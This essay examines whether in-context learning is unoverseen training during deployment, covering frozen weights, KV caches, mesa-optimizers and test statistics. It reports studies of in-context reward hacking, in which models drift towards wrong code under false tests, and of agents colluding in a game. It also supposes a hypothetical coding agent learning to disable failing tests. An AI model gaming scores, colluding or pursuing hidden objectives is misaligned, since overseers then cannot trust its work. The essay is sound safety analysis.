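# Whether in-context learning amounts to unsupervised training during deployment

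## What is fixed when a model is released and what still changes

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task, a style or a fact from the text it is processing, while the model itself stays exactly as its developer released it. It lets one chatbot translate, summarise and write code without a separate version for each job. People disagree about what it means for safety. Developers test a model before release, but only on texts they chose. After release, the model processes a great deal of text that no tester has seen, and its behaviour shifts in response. Some people regard that shift as further training that nobody oversees. Others reply that no training takes place, or that the original training already determined how the model responds to new text. Each position depends on which parts of a released model can change.

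### Weights, tokens and context

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. The function's output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection in the model's network. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights.

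Everything the function takes in at a given moment is its context. That covers a good deal more than the user's last question. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for companies that build on its Claude models, counts the standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, the results that tools send back, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. The page likens all this to a working memory and contrasts it with the body of text used in training. In symbols, the model computes

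$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights and the x's are the tokens of the context. Release fixes θ. It does nothing to fix the x's.

How the x's get their effect matters to the dispute, so the mechanism is worth a closer look. Most leading models are transformers, a design in which each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens, and a further step then transforms each token separately. Attention is the only operation through which one token can affect another, as Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, point out. It works like this. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, which belong to the weights, and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It compares the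 newest token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, turns the scores into fractions that sum to one, and uses those fractions to average the values:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\,v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The three matrices are the same for every text, but the layer computes the fractions $a_{ti}$ anew from each text. Information can therefore take different routes through the model even though the weights are frozen.

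The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. A token on page one can affect a token on page three hundred only through this cache. According to Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, the weights of Llama-3-70B take up 140 gigabytes regardless of the text's length, while the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token (80 layers, eight pairs of key and value vectors per layer, 128 numbers per vector, two bytes per number). At 300,000 tokens the cache would take up about 98 gigabytes, and somewhere past 425,000 it would be larger than the weights.

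The cache's size in bytes is a poor measure of learning, because anyone with the text and the weights can recompute the cache. Still, a model in the middle of a long job holds a large amount of information that did not exist when its developer tested it, and that information helps determine every token it produces.

### From training to deployment

Training-time assurance is the evidence about a model's behaviour that its developer gathers before release. It is rarely a proof, though people often call it a guarantee. It builds up over a sequence of stages that overlap in practice.

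Pretraining is the longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining contributes indirectly to assurance about the model's behaviour. Developers filter some harmful material and some dangerous knowledge out of the text beforehand, so they know roughly what it contains. But nobody reads it all, and developers can infer little from its contents about how the finished model will act.

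Post-training does more to shape how the model behaves. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Much of the behaviour users rely on, such as following instructions or refusing to help with a crime, comes from this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers as alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification. This is sensible engineering, but it means that developers have tuned the model against some of the tests later used as evidence.

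After training, the developer stops adjusting the weights and saves them to a file. Laboratory test results apply to the model customers use later only if its weights are the same. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that an updated version gets a new name. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison reposted on his blog, that every server loads the same file from "a frozen pristine copy" and that he could see nowhere for drift to occur. His explanation is convincing about the file, but it does not cover what happens in a conversation after the file has loaded.

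People use a model as part of a larger system, and the freeze covers only the model. The rest of the system includes filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, connections to the web, and tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, the request router and the safety classifiers around a model can change while its weights do not.

Evaluation supplies the most direct evidence. Testers run the model, with its weights frozen, on a set of contexts and record its outputs. A good result shows that the model behaved acceptably with those weights on those contexts. Concluding that it will behave acceptably in use requires assuming that the test contexts represent the real ones well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It attributes the gap to outdated tests, narrow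 tasks, and models that saw the test questions during training. In-context learning may widen the gap, but the gap would exist without it.

Once users have access to a system, developers continue to gather evidence about it by tracking complaints and incidents. If they respond by training the model further, the new weights must be tested too. Developers also rely on more than the tests before release. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) describes a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, the others still work. Anyone who argues that in-context learning escapes training-time assurance therefore also has to consider whether the later safeguards cover it.

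### What counts as in-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the term "in-context learning" widely known. The paper introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 175 billion weights. At the time, researchers usually got a model to do a new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed. They wrote a description of the task into the context, usually with 10 to 100 solved examples, and had the model continue the text. For example, if the context pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye", the model should continue with "au revoir". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was higher than the previous best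 from specially trained models under the same closed-book conditions, in which a model may not look anything up.

Brown and colleagues described two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining adjusts the weights over a vast number of documents. In the inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", the model adapts to a single document as it processes it. They deliberately took no position on whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognises one it met in training. According to an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab, part of the puzzle is that the model was trained only to predict the next token, not to learn from examples.

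Later definitions are broader. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) treat learning from lists of solved examples as a narrow special case. They compare the best possible predictor that sees everything so far in a sequence with the best possible predictor that sees only the present item and its position. If the first has lower expected loss, the standard measure of prediction error, then learning from context is possible, and a model trained on such sequences will acquire some form of it. This definition includes following an instruction, playing a role, extending a series of measurements, and working out what "it" refers to in a sentence. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines the term about as broadly, as any ability of a model to adapt to and learn from a given context.

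Lampinen and colleagues concede that a definition this broad may look empty. They argue that a model that correctly answers questions using a truly novel definition from its context has learned something in any ordinary sense of the word. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on mathematical grounds, but grants that in-context learning does not explicitly encode what the model observes.

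Broadly defined, in-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour that its context causes while its weights stay the same. This definition is more useful for questions of safety than a narrow one, because the text that influences a deployed system seldom comes as neat pairs of questions and answers. But it also means that in-context learning happens all the time, mostly harmlessly, so describing a change as "learning" is not by itself a reason for concern.

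### A coding agent on one company's codebase

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a file editor and a command line, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Suppose a company has an agent work on its codebase for several days. The agent opens source files, runs tests, and reads error messages, old tickets and colleagues' comments. All of this enters the context, along with the agent's own plans and code, and soon adds up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens, while current Claude models can hold up to a million.

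Much of what the agent picks up is what the company wants. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) uses nearly the same case as its first illustration, in which a model writing a new file for a software repository can match the style and content of the existing files. But suppose that engineers at this company, when short of time, disable failing tests and leave a note to fix them later. The repository contains dozens of these notes, and nothing marks the practice as bad. An agent that has learned the naming conventions by the third day might learn this habit too. Experiments would be needed to show how often real agents do this.

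Compaction and resets affect how long any such habit could last. When the context is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the work so far and replaces the full history with the summary. This step is called compaction, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains it for lay readers. A habit can survive compaction if the summary preserves it. At the end of the session, the software discards the context altogether. After this reset, the next session starts from the same state as the one before, unless the system has persistent memory, meaning notes or other stored state carried into later sessions. The weights stay the same throughout.

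### Two meanings of "unsupervised" and three of "training"

In machine learning, "unsupervised" describes data without correct answers attached. Brown and colleagues use it this way in "unsupervised pre-training", and Lampinen and colleagues use it for in-context learning when the context contains practice problems but no solutions. "Unlabelled" is a clearer word for this sense. In everyday speech, a process is unsupervised when nobody responsible is watching. A language model's learning is unsupervised in this second sense when nobody responsible for the model selects or checks what it learns from, and "unoverseen" is an unambiguous word for that.

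Either property can easily occur without the other. Pretraining text is mostly unlabelled, but the developer gathers and filters it. The coding agent gets something close to a label each time a test passes or fails, but the developer who vouched for the model sees none of it. The safety dispute is mostly about unoverseen data, and oversight comes in degrees. The company chose the repository, and one of its engineers may well review the agent's changes, even if nobody has checked what a model would learn from the repository.

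"Training" is harder to define. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025), a study of models trained on biological sequences, describes learning in the standard way, as explicit, repeated updates to the weights that reduce the loss. This definition combines changing the weights with optimisation, but either can occur alone. Rounding off a model's weights to save memory changes them without optimising its predictions. Trying fifty prompts and keeping the one with the best score is a form of optimisation that leaves the weights unchanged. Outside machine learning, the word is used more loosely. Training a new employee means bringing about a lasting change in their behaviour through experience, without specifying what changes in their brain.

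If training means a change of weights, the coding agent undergoes none, because in-context learning by definition leaves the weights fixed. Whether it undergoes optimisation is a harder question. Some researchers describe the effect of a context as an implicit weight update, a hypothetical change to the weights that would have had the same effect on the output. *Learning without training* (2025) is part of this work. If training means a lasting change of behaviour, the answer depends on how long the change must last. A habit picked up on Monday may persist until the session ends on Thursday, long enough to affect a great deal of code, and then vanish at the reset. Training-time assurance is also about behaviour. If a developer reports that a model does not switch off failing tests, identical weights support that claim only to the extent that the developer tested the model in contexts like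 the one the agent has built up by Thursday.

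## The case that in-context learning is training nobody oversees

When a developer fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on chosen examples, it knows which examples it used and can test the resulting model. A company that has an agent work through its codebase for four days also changes the agent's behavior, but with examples the developer never saw. People who call in-context learning a form of training start from this similarity.

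### The argument in premises

Different people stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs:

1. Training is the shaping of a model's behaviour by data.
2. Contexts are data, and they shape a model's behaviour.
3. Developers obtained their training-time assurance for behaviour under data that they chose.
4. Developers do not choose the data that a model meets in deployment.
5. Therefore part of what shapes a deployed model's behaviour is unoverseen.

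Taken literally, premise 1 is too generous. Pressing the keys of a calculator also shapes its output by data, and nobody calls that training. A defender can repair the premise by asking for more: the data must change how the model handles some further input. Write D for the data, x for a later question and y for the answer. Fine-tuning and a context then compare like this:

$$\text{fine-tuning: } p_{\theta(D)}(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{context: } p_{\theta}(y \mid D, x)$$

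After fine-tuning has changed the weights θ, the developer can discard the data, whereas a context must be present every time the model answers. Either way, a different D gives a different function from questions to answers. The calculator does not meet this stricter criterion, but the coding agent does, because dozens of notes about disabled tests can change what it does with the next test that fails.

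Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, regards in-context learning as a genuine, though transient, form of learning. *Context Collapse* (2026) more cautiously describes it as an ability that blurs the traditional boundary between training and inference (running a finished model). Some people go further and hold that the KV cache and a weight update hardly differ in principle.

Premise 1 matters less than the dispute over the word "training" suggests, because the conclusion follows from the other three premises without it. Dropping it removes only the expectations that people carry over from training, such as that narrow data can have broad effects, or that rewarding a score teaches a model to game the score. So the objection that the weights never change counts against premise 1 but doesn't refute the conclusion. The objection that contexts reset also counts against premise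 1 if training has to leave a lasting mark, and it limits how much harm the conclusion can describe.

A stronger objection is that pretraining already settled how a model responds to contexts. If developers tested the model's general way of responding to text, their assurance would extend beyond the particular texts they chose, which would weaken premise 3. Some versions of the objection add that a context only selects among behaviours the model already had, which would also weaken premise 2. A more practical objection, to premise 4, is that the companies that use a model often do some oversight themselves.

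However its terms are defined, the argument also does not by itself show that learning nobody oversees is unsafe, or even unpredictable. Evidence from data that developers chose can hold for data they did not choose, just as engineers test a bridge with some loads and infer how it will carry others. To show that the learning is unsafe or unpredictable, a proponent has to say how strongly contexts shape behaviour and in what way.

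### Weak, middle and strong versions

The weak version is only that a model's behaviour depends on its context. This is true by construction, and equally true of a spreadsheet. It implies only that test results apply most directly to the contexts tested. If that were enough to void training-time assurance, no software could meet the standard.

The middle version adds that the dependence is large, general and untested. Each of these claims could be false independently of the others. "Large" means that contexts change behaviour enough to matter, for example from repairing failing tests to switching them off. "General" means that the change spreads beyond the subject of the data, so that an agent that picks up sloppy testing habits also becomes less candid in its reports to the engineers. "Untested" means that the developer's evaluations contained nothing much like these contexts. Experiments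 on drift provide evidence on the first two claims, and inspecting a developer's test suite would settle the third. If the middle version is right, developers need to test with long, messy, realistic contexts and keep monitoring behaviour after release. That is expensive, but more evidence of the usual kind would help.

The strong version holds that in-context learning is an optimisation process with its own objective. The idea comes from safety research on mesa-optimizers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training adjusts a model to minimise a loss, and that a model that must handle many different inputs can do better by planning, to search for a good answer, than by memorising an answer for each situation. A model that searches in this way is a mesa-optimizer. The objective of its search need not match the training loss, because the two only have to agree on the training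 data. The same account gives the example of evolution, which "optimized" humans for leaving offspring, while humans pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. A model that has its own objective and can detect that it is in training might behave well until training stops. Passing more tests would then prove little, and developers would have to look inside the model or restrict what it can do.

Optimisation alone does not establish the strong version, which requires an objective that can differ from both the training loss and the user's purpose. *When Context Sticks* (2026) treats the transformer as a "learned inner-loop optimizer" that updates its hypothesis with every new token. *Context Collapse* describes research in which simplified transformers, trained on a standard curve-fitting problem, learned to carry out one step of gradient descent, the procedure that ordinary training uses to adjust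 weights. But such a model optimises its fit to the examples in the context, which is what its training rewarded, so it has no separate objective of the kind the strong version requires. *When Context Sticks* also mentions a rival account, in which the model infers which task it faces instead of searching for a solution.

The strong version has another problem that its proponents seldom address. If the stray objective is in the weights, ordinary training put it there, using data the developer chose. That would be a serious failure of assurance during training, but the lack of oversight over contexts would not have caused it. To blame the context, proponents would have to show that it supplies the objective or at least activates a dormant one.

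### Why people hold it

Millière argues that a language model is risky for the same reason it is useful. Developers want a model that adapts to whatever instructions and documents it receives, and such a model will also adapt to the wrong ones. Millière concludes that alignment (making a system's behaviour fit the norms people set for it) is hard to achieve without severely damaging the model's capabilities. This explains why developers cannot simply switch in-context learning off, but not how often the adaptation goes wrong in ordinary use.

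Stephanie Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* is mainly about continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its knowledge and skills as the world changes. Chan, who wrote the broad definition of in-context learning with Lampinen, gave the talk at a conference in 2025 and again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. Chan observes that developers run their safety tests on a static model at release, and argues that nobody can assume the results still hold if the model keeps changing. With current methods, it would cost too much to continually repeat either the tests or the reinforcement learning that gave the model its desirable behaviour. In the abstract, Chan attributes both problems to techniques that assume "a single static base model".

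Most of this concerns systems that do not exist yet, an objection Chan anticipates. Under the heading "It's not hypothetical", the slides list in-context learning and fine-tuning as present-day examples of "weak continual learning". The harms Chan lists for in-context learning are hyperstition, in which expectations bring about their own fulfilment, and side effects that, unlike those of ordinary reward hacking, appear only after deployment. For fine-tuning, Chan cites a finding that even harmless, commonly used datasets may weaken a model's safety training.

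Chan qualifies this classification. Elsewhere in the same talk, Chan lists in-context learning among the "hacks" that stand in for real continual learning, along with retraining from scratch and looking things up in a database. Chan calls it incomplete because what is learned vanishes after every instance and so does not accumulate. Chan also does not treat it purely as a hazard, and in a later talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, describes tests of whether it can protect a network from losing old knowledge while it learns new material. One step in the argument fits in-context learning badly. Chan criticises the assumption that models are static, but the base model is static while it processes a context, even though its behaviour changes. Chan also suggests some tests that might still work on changing models, such as classifiers that run during deployment.

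In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025), Seth Herd points out that a change of belief can matter as much as a change of goal. An agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or some AIs. Its stated aims would stay the same, but it would apply them very differently. Herd is mainly concerned with memory that outlasts a session, but suggests that a long chat history may be enough, and mentions reports of language models that drifted into radical statements during long conversations with each other. Herd calls this evidence anecdotal. The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits the middle version well because it needs no new objective.

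### Who chooses the data

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of six posts by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what developers lose when a model learns during deployment. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes the control that developers have during post-training. They can remove or repair tasks that reward bad behaviour, and mix in enough material about good conduct to keep the model behaving well. An agent that learns on the job might do most of its learning from data that nobody selected with safety in mind. Subramani and colleagues compare this to a new phase of post-training with a different objective, which is to do well at whatever job the agent has.

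They illustrate the risk with human workers. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. An agent might likewise develop whatever traits score well in its workplace. Some workplaces would plausibly reward misconduct, and researchers understand too little about how models generalise to say which lessons would spread.

This argument is about continual learning, which Subramani and colleagues define by persistent updates during deployment. In the introduction to *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, they count effective in-context learning over very long contexts as a form of continual learning, though a weaker one than weight updates that last indefinitely. The loss of control over data is just as complete in a single context that ends in a reset. The developer doesn't choose the data in the company's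 repository, whether the agent forgets it at the reset or remembers it for a year.

Subramani and colleagues worry that safety measures will lose their "last-mover advantage", the benefit of coming after everything else that shapes the model. This concern also applies to in-context learning, where safety training never had that advantage, because the model reads the context after the training is finished. But this has been true for as long as people have used chatbots, and safety training still changes how chatbots behave, so a context evidently does not always override safety training just by coming later.

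Other parts of the argument are weaker. Subramani and colleagues consider all the risks they describe much more severe when nobody can read the updates and when the updates are unbounded, meaning the agent can move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. A single context looks safe on both counts, because it has a maximum length, a person can read it, and deleting it restores the tested model.

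The length limit and readability of prompts are only partly reassuring. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares adapting a model through its weights, through its prompts (the instructions and examples it receives) and through selection among its outputs. It shows that a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite but gives no useful bound on how far any of them can shift the distribution of outputs. One line of instruction may change behaviour substantially, while many pages may do almost nothing. A reviewer can also read every word of a prompt and still fail to foresee its effect. These limits are serious for a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which few people will read anyway.

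The analogy with billable hours is the part of the case least certain to apply to in-context learning. Workers and fine-tuned models change because something reinforces behaviour that was rewarded, but a context contains no rule that does this. An agent may read that a shortcut earned a high score and treat this as a tip, a warning or noise. Experiments are needed to determine whether it drifts towards whatever scores well.

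### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws, without doing the task the score was meant to measure. People usually worry about it during training, when the score drives changes to the weights. *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking* (Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt, 2024) describes the same failure with the weights fixed. A model acts, reads feedback on the result and tries again, and over repeated rounds its behaviour shifts towards whatever earns better feedback and away from what its users want. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats hacking during training and hacking during use as separate problems.

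Wahi gives a test for the clearest cases. Let $\hat J_t$ be the average score in round t and $J_t$ the average quality by an independent measure. Optimisation has gone too far when

$$\hat J_{t+1} > \hat J_t \quad \text{and} \quad J_{t+1} < J_t$$

so that the score improves while the work gets worse. A score that rises while quality stays flat is a milder form of the same problem.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, ran an experiment close to the coding agent's situation. They took 184 programming problems, each with visible and hidden tests, and swapped the expected answers of two visible tests so that no correct program could pass them. The model wrote a program, saw one failing test and revised the program, for up to eight rounds. It could not change the tests. Chen and colleagues measured quality by the share of programs that passed the hidden tests, which were correct.

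All six models that Chen and colleagues compared got worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 60.5% after one round of feedback and 51.2% after eight, although it improved steadily on the original problems. GPT-5 dropped from 82.4% to 71.4% after one round, then swung between about 73% and 80% and finished at 78.1%. Chen and colleagues say it swung because it tended to pass whichever test it saw last, so a correct test often undid the damage from a wrong one.

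Models often treated a false test as evidence that they had misunderstood the problem. In one problem, a shopper can steal items only while the cashier is busy, and a false test required a total of zero where no stealing was possible. The revised program let the shopper skip the checkout and returned zero for every input. Chen and colleagues call this kind of error semantic drifting, and it made up 40 to 70% of errors for most models. Crude cheating, such as adding a special rule that returns the required answer for one input, was rare in most models.

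These mistakes are weak evidence of a private objective. Nobody could tell the models that a test was wrong, and a junior programmer who trusts the test suite would make many of the same mistakes. GPT-5's reversals count more directly against the strong version of the claim, because a system pursuing its own goal through the session should not change course with each new message. Claude's steady decline looks more like accumulation, but it may only be accumulating errors.

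*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models chase reward. Its models solved mathematics problems either directly, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The weights stayed fixed while a record of choices and rewards built up in the context. After up to five rounds of easy problems, on which the tool was seldom worth the larger deduction, the models were given hard ones. The table shows how often each model used the tool on hard problems and how often it answered them correctly.

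| Model | Tool use, start | Tool use, after five rounds | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The last two models had received extra training to use the tool when appropriate, and they lost the most accuracy. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the rates in the table work out at about 2.5 units per hard problem at the start and 2.0 after five rounds, and the other three models also earned less. These losses suggest that Han and colleagues are wrong to describe the process as agents giving up their trained constraints for "self-interested strategies". A model seeking reward would have kept paying for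 the tool on problems where a right answer was worth 5.0 units. The models seem to have carried over a habit from easy problems to hard ones, where it was unsuitable. This is good evidence for the middle version's claim that effects spread, but poor evidence that the models were pursuing an objective.

A second experiment by Han and colleagues fits reward-seeking better. In each round, eight agents chose simultaneously whether to collude, then saw everyone's choices before the next round. Collusion multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough others joined in and by 0.8 if too few did. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion grew over the rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged further collusion. The agents responded to the payoffs, but the game itself supplied them, so the result shows models pursuing an objective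 that somebody wrote into the context.

Two other findings make it harder to read in-context hacking as a sign that the model has acquired a new objective. First, models can game a reward without any rounds of feedback. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models earned high visible reward while doing badly on hidden safety objectives, without any training on the task. Where that happens, the context has revealed a tendency that was already there. Second, a loop may optimise even if the model in it learns nothing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly rewrite code to raise an easily computed measure of performance, sometimes at the expense of the real goal. If the software around a model keeps the best-scoring attempt each time, the score will tend to climb through selection alone. This is why Wahi's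 distinction between selection and prompts matters, as an increase in score is not enough to distinguish the two.

Chen and colleagues also found that training strongly affects how badly models behave in context. Reinforcement learning for coding raised the number of hacking errors from 229 to 855 in one small model and from 61 to 196 in another. Adding false tests to the training data cut the first model's errors from 855 to 85, but the model then followed correct feedback 52% of the time, down from 65%. These results suggest that developers have some control over in-context learning, because they can change in advance how a model responds to feedback they did not choose.

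In-context reward hacking is probably the best evidence for the strong version, but it supports the middle version much better. Showing that the model has an objective of its own would require different evidence. Experimenters could remove the score halfway through a session and see whether the model still pursues it, give the model a plain instruction that conflicts with the score, or switch to an unrelated task in the same context and see whether the model keeps pursuing the score there.

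## The case that nothing is trained because weights stay fixed and contexts reset

In all the experiments on in-context reward hacking, the model's weights did not change, and a fresh session would have restored its original behaviour. Many people conclude from this that nothing was trained. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. By that definition, a user who tells a chatbot that it did well teaches it nothing. The article calls this "a good thing", because otherwise malicious users could easily make a model racist.

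### One function, tested and then released

A better version of the argument doesn't depend on how anyone defines learning. With its weights fixed, the model is a single function from contexts to outputs. A context full of notes about disabled tests is one more input to that function. The model would have responded to it the same way during the developer's evaluations as on the fourth day of the coding job, because the weights already determined the response, even though nobody had tried that input. On this view, an agent that starts to disable tests is responding to a new input and has not itself changed, just as a calculator doesn't change when someone types in a larger number.

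*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why fixed weights matter for safety testing. A government institute that examines a frozen model is testing the same model that users will get, so its evaluation "remains valid until the next discrete update". The post contrasts this with continual learning, in which a coding assistant's weights would change each time users accepted or rejected its suggestions, and after six months the institute's report would describe a model that no longer existed.

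The post classes retrieved documents and remembered chats as safe because they change only the context, and someone can delete a document that turns out to be harmful. If the same material has altered the weights, someone has to reverse the change without damaging anything else. The post compares this to brain surgery, and nobody can do it reliably.

The model is a fixed function, but its outputs can still vary because software usually picks each token at random from the model's distribution. The same context can therefore produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures this variation by running 90 prompts repeatedly, for a total of 9,000 outputs per model. The failure rate on each prompt stays fixed, but one good answer is little evidence of what that rate is.

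### What resets secure

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Nothing in the context changes the weights, so whatever a model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Knoche, like Chan, treats this as a limit on what models can do, but it also has several advantages for safety.

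Fixed weights make an agent's behavior easier to reproduce. Suppose the company finds that its agent disabled a test on the third day. An investigator with the full log can load the same weights, replay the session up to that point and sample the next step a hundred times, then remove one engineer's note and see whether the agent disables the test less often. If the weights had been changing all week, this would require a saved copy of the model from just before the mistake. Outsiders have to take it partly on trust that the weights stayed fixed because, according to the Oxford post, companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

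Rollback is nearly as simple, though deleting the harmful document is not always enough. The agent may already have written plans and code influenced by it, and those remain in the context. The operator then has to return to a point before the document came in or start again, but both are easy compared with repairing weights.

Resets also stop small effects from adding up across users. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical model that learns from user satisfaction. Many people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations the model would learn to refuse less, without anyone attacking it. With frozen weights, an argument that overcomes a refusal in one conversation has no effect on the next user's. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, interviewed in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says that a model that kept learning could also behave differently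 for different users.

The drawback is that a frozen model doesn't learn from its mistakes either. If some context makes it fail one time in ten, it will fail one time in ten for everybody who supplies that context, until the developer intervenes.

Finally, a reset confines whatever the model has picked up to one session, but it doesn't undo what the model has done. If an agent merged code with its tests switched off on Wednesday, the code is still there after Thursday's reset. Systems with persistent memory also carry some of what the model picked up into later sessions.

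### From "fixed" to "already evaluated"

*Teaching AI to learn* quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who shares Chan's worry about safety tests on models that keep learning. That worry implies that old tests can be relied on only if the weights stay fixed. The Oxford post goes further and treats fixed weights as sufficient, saying that an evaluation stays valid until the next update.

They would be sufficient if testers could try every input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different contexts of just 20 tokens. Knoche concedes that guaranteeing safety for every input to a fixed function is "already hard". Testers can only try a sample, and they can use statistics to work out fairly exactly how much that sample supports.

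Suppose that a fraction $q$ of sessions end in some failure, and that testers run $N$ independent sessions and see none. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-q)^N$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If the failure rate were above $3/N$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ tests would be less than 5%, so $3/N$ is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. Ten thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.03%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

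A service that handles a million sessions a day could have 300 failures a day and still satisfy a bound of 0.03%. Testers can't feasibly confirm very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that they would need about three billion clean runs to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

Clean tests still have value, but a test of ordinary size gives useful evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, should change the odds between two possible harm rates for a model. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3.

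The $3/N$ rule also has conditions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists them for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testers must be able to recognise a failure, the tests must be independent of one another, and the mix of tests must match the mix of real demands. Reactor software meets the independence condition because operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so it always starts from the same state. Context resets meet this condition for a language model in the same way, which is another advantage of resetting.

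But each session then counts as only one independent trial, however many messages it contains, because the model's response to each message depends on the messages before it. Bounding the coding agent's failure rate at 0.03% per job would take 10,000 jobs without a failure, each lasting days. Its failures are also harder to recognise than a reactor's failure to shut down, because someone has to read the agent's work closely to find, for example, that it disabled a test for a bad reason.

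### When real use differs from the tests

Fixed weights do nothing to make the mix of tests match the mix of real use. Some mismatch is tolerable if its size is known. Let $Q(c)$ be the probability of a context $c$ in testing, $P(c)$ its probability in deployment, and $f(c)$ the probability that the model fails on it. If no context is more than $r$ times as likely in deployment as in testing, then

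$$\sum_c P(c)\,f(c) \;\le\; r\sum_c Q(c)\,f(c) \;\le\; r\cdot\frac{3}{N}$$

where the last step holds with 95% confidence. The same $f$ appears on both sides because the weights are the same, and this is exactly what the freeze contributes. Everything else depends on $r$. With 10,000 clean tests and $r = 100$, the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%, and it would take a million clean tests to bring it back down.

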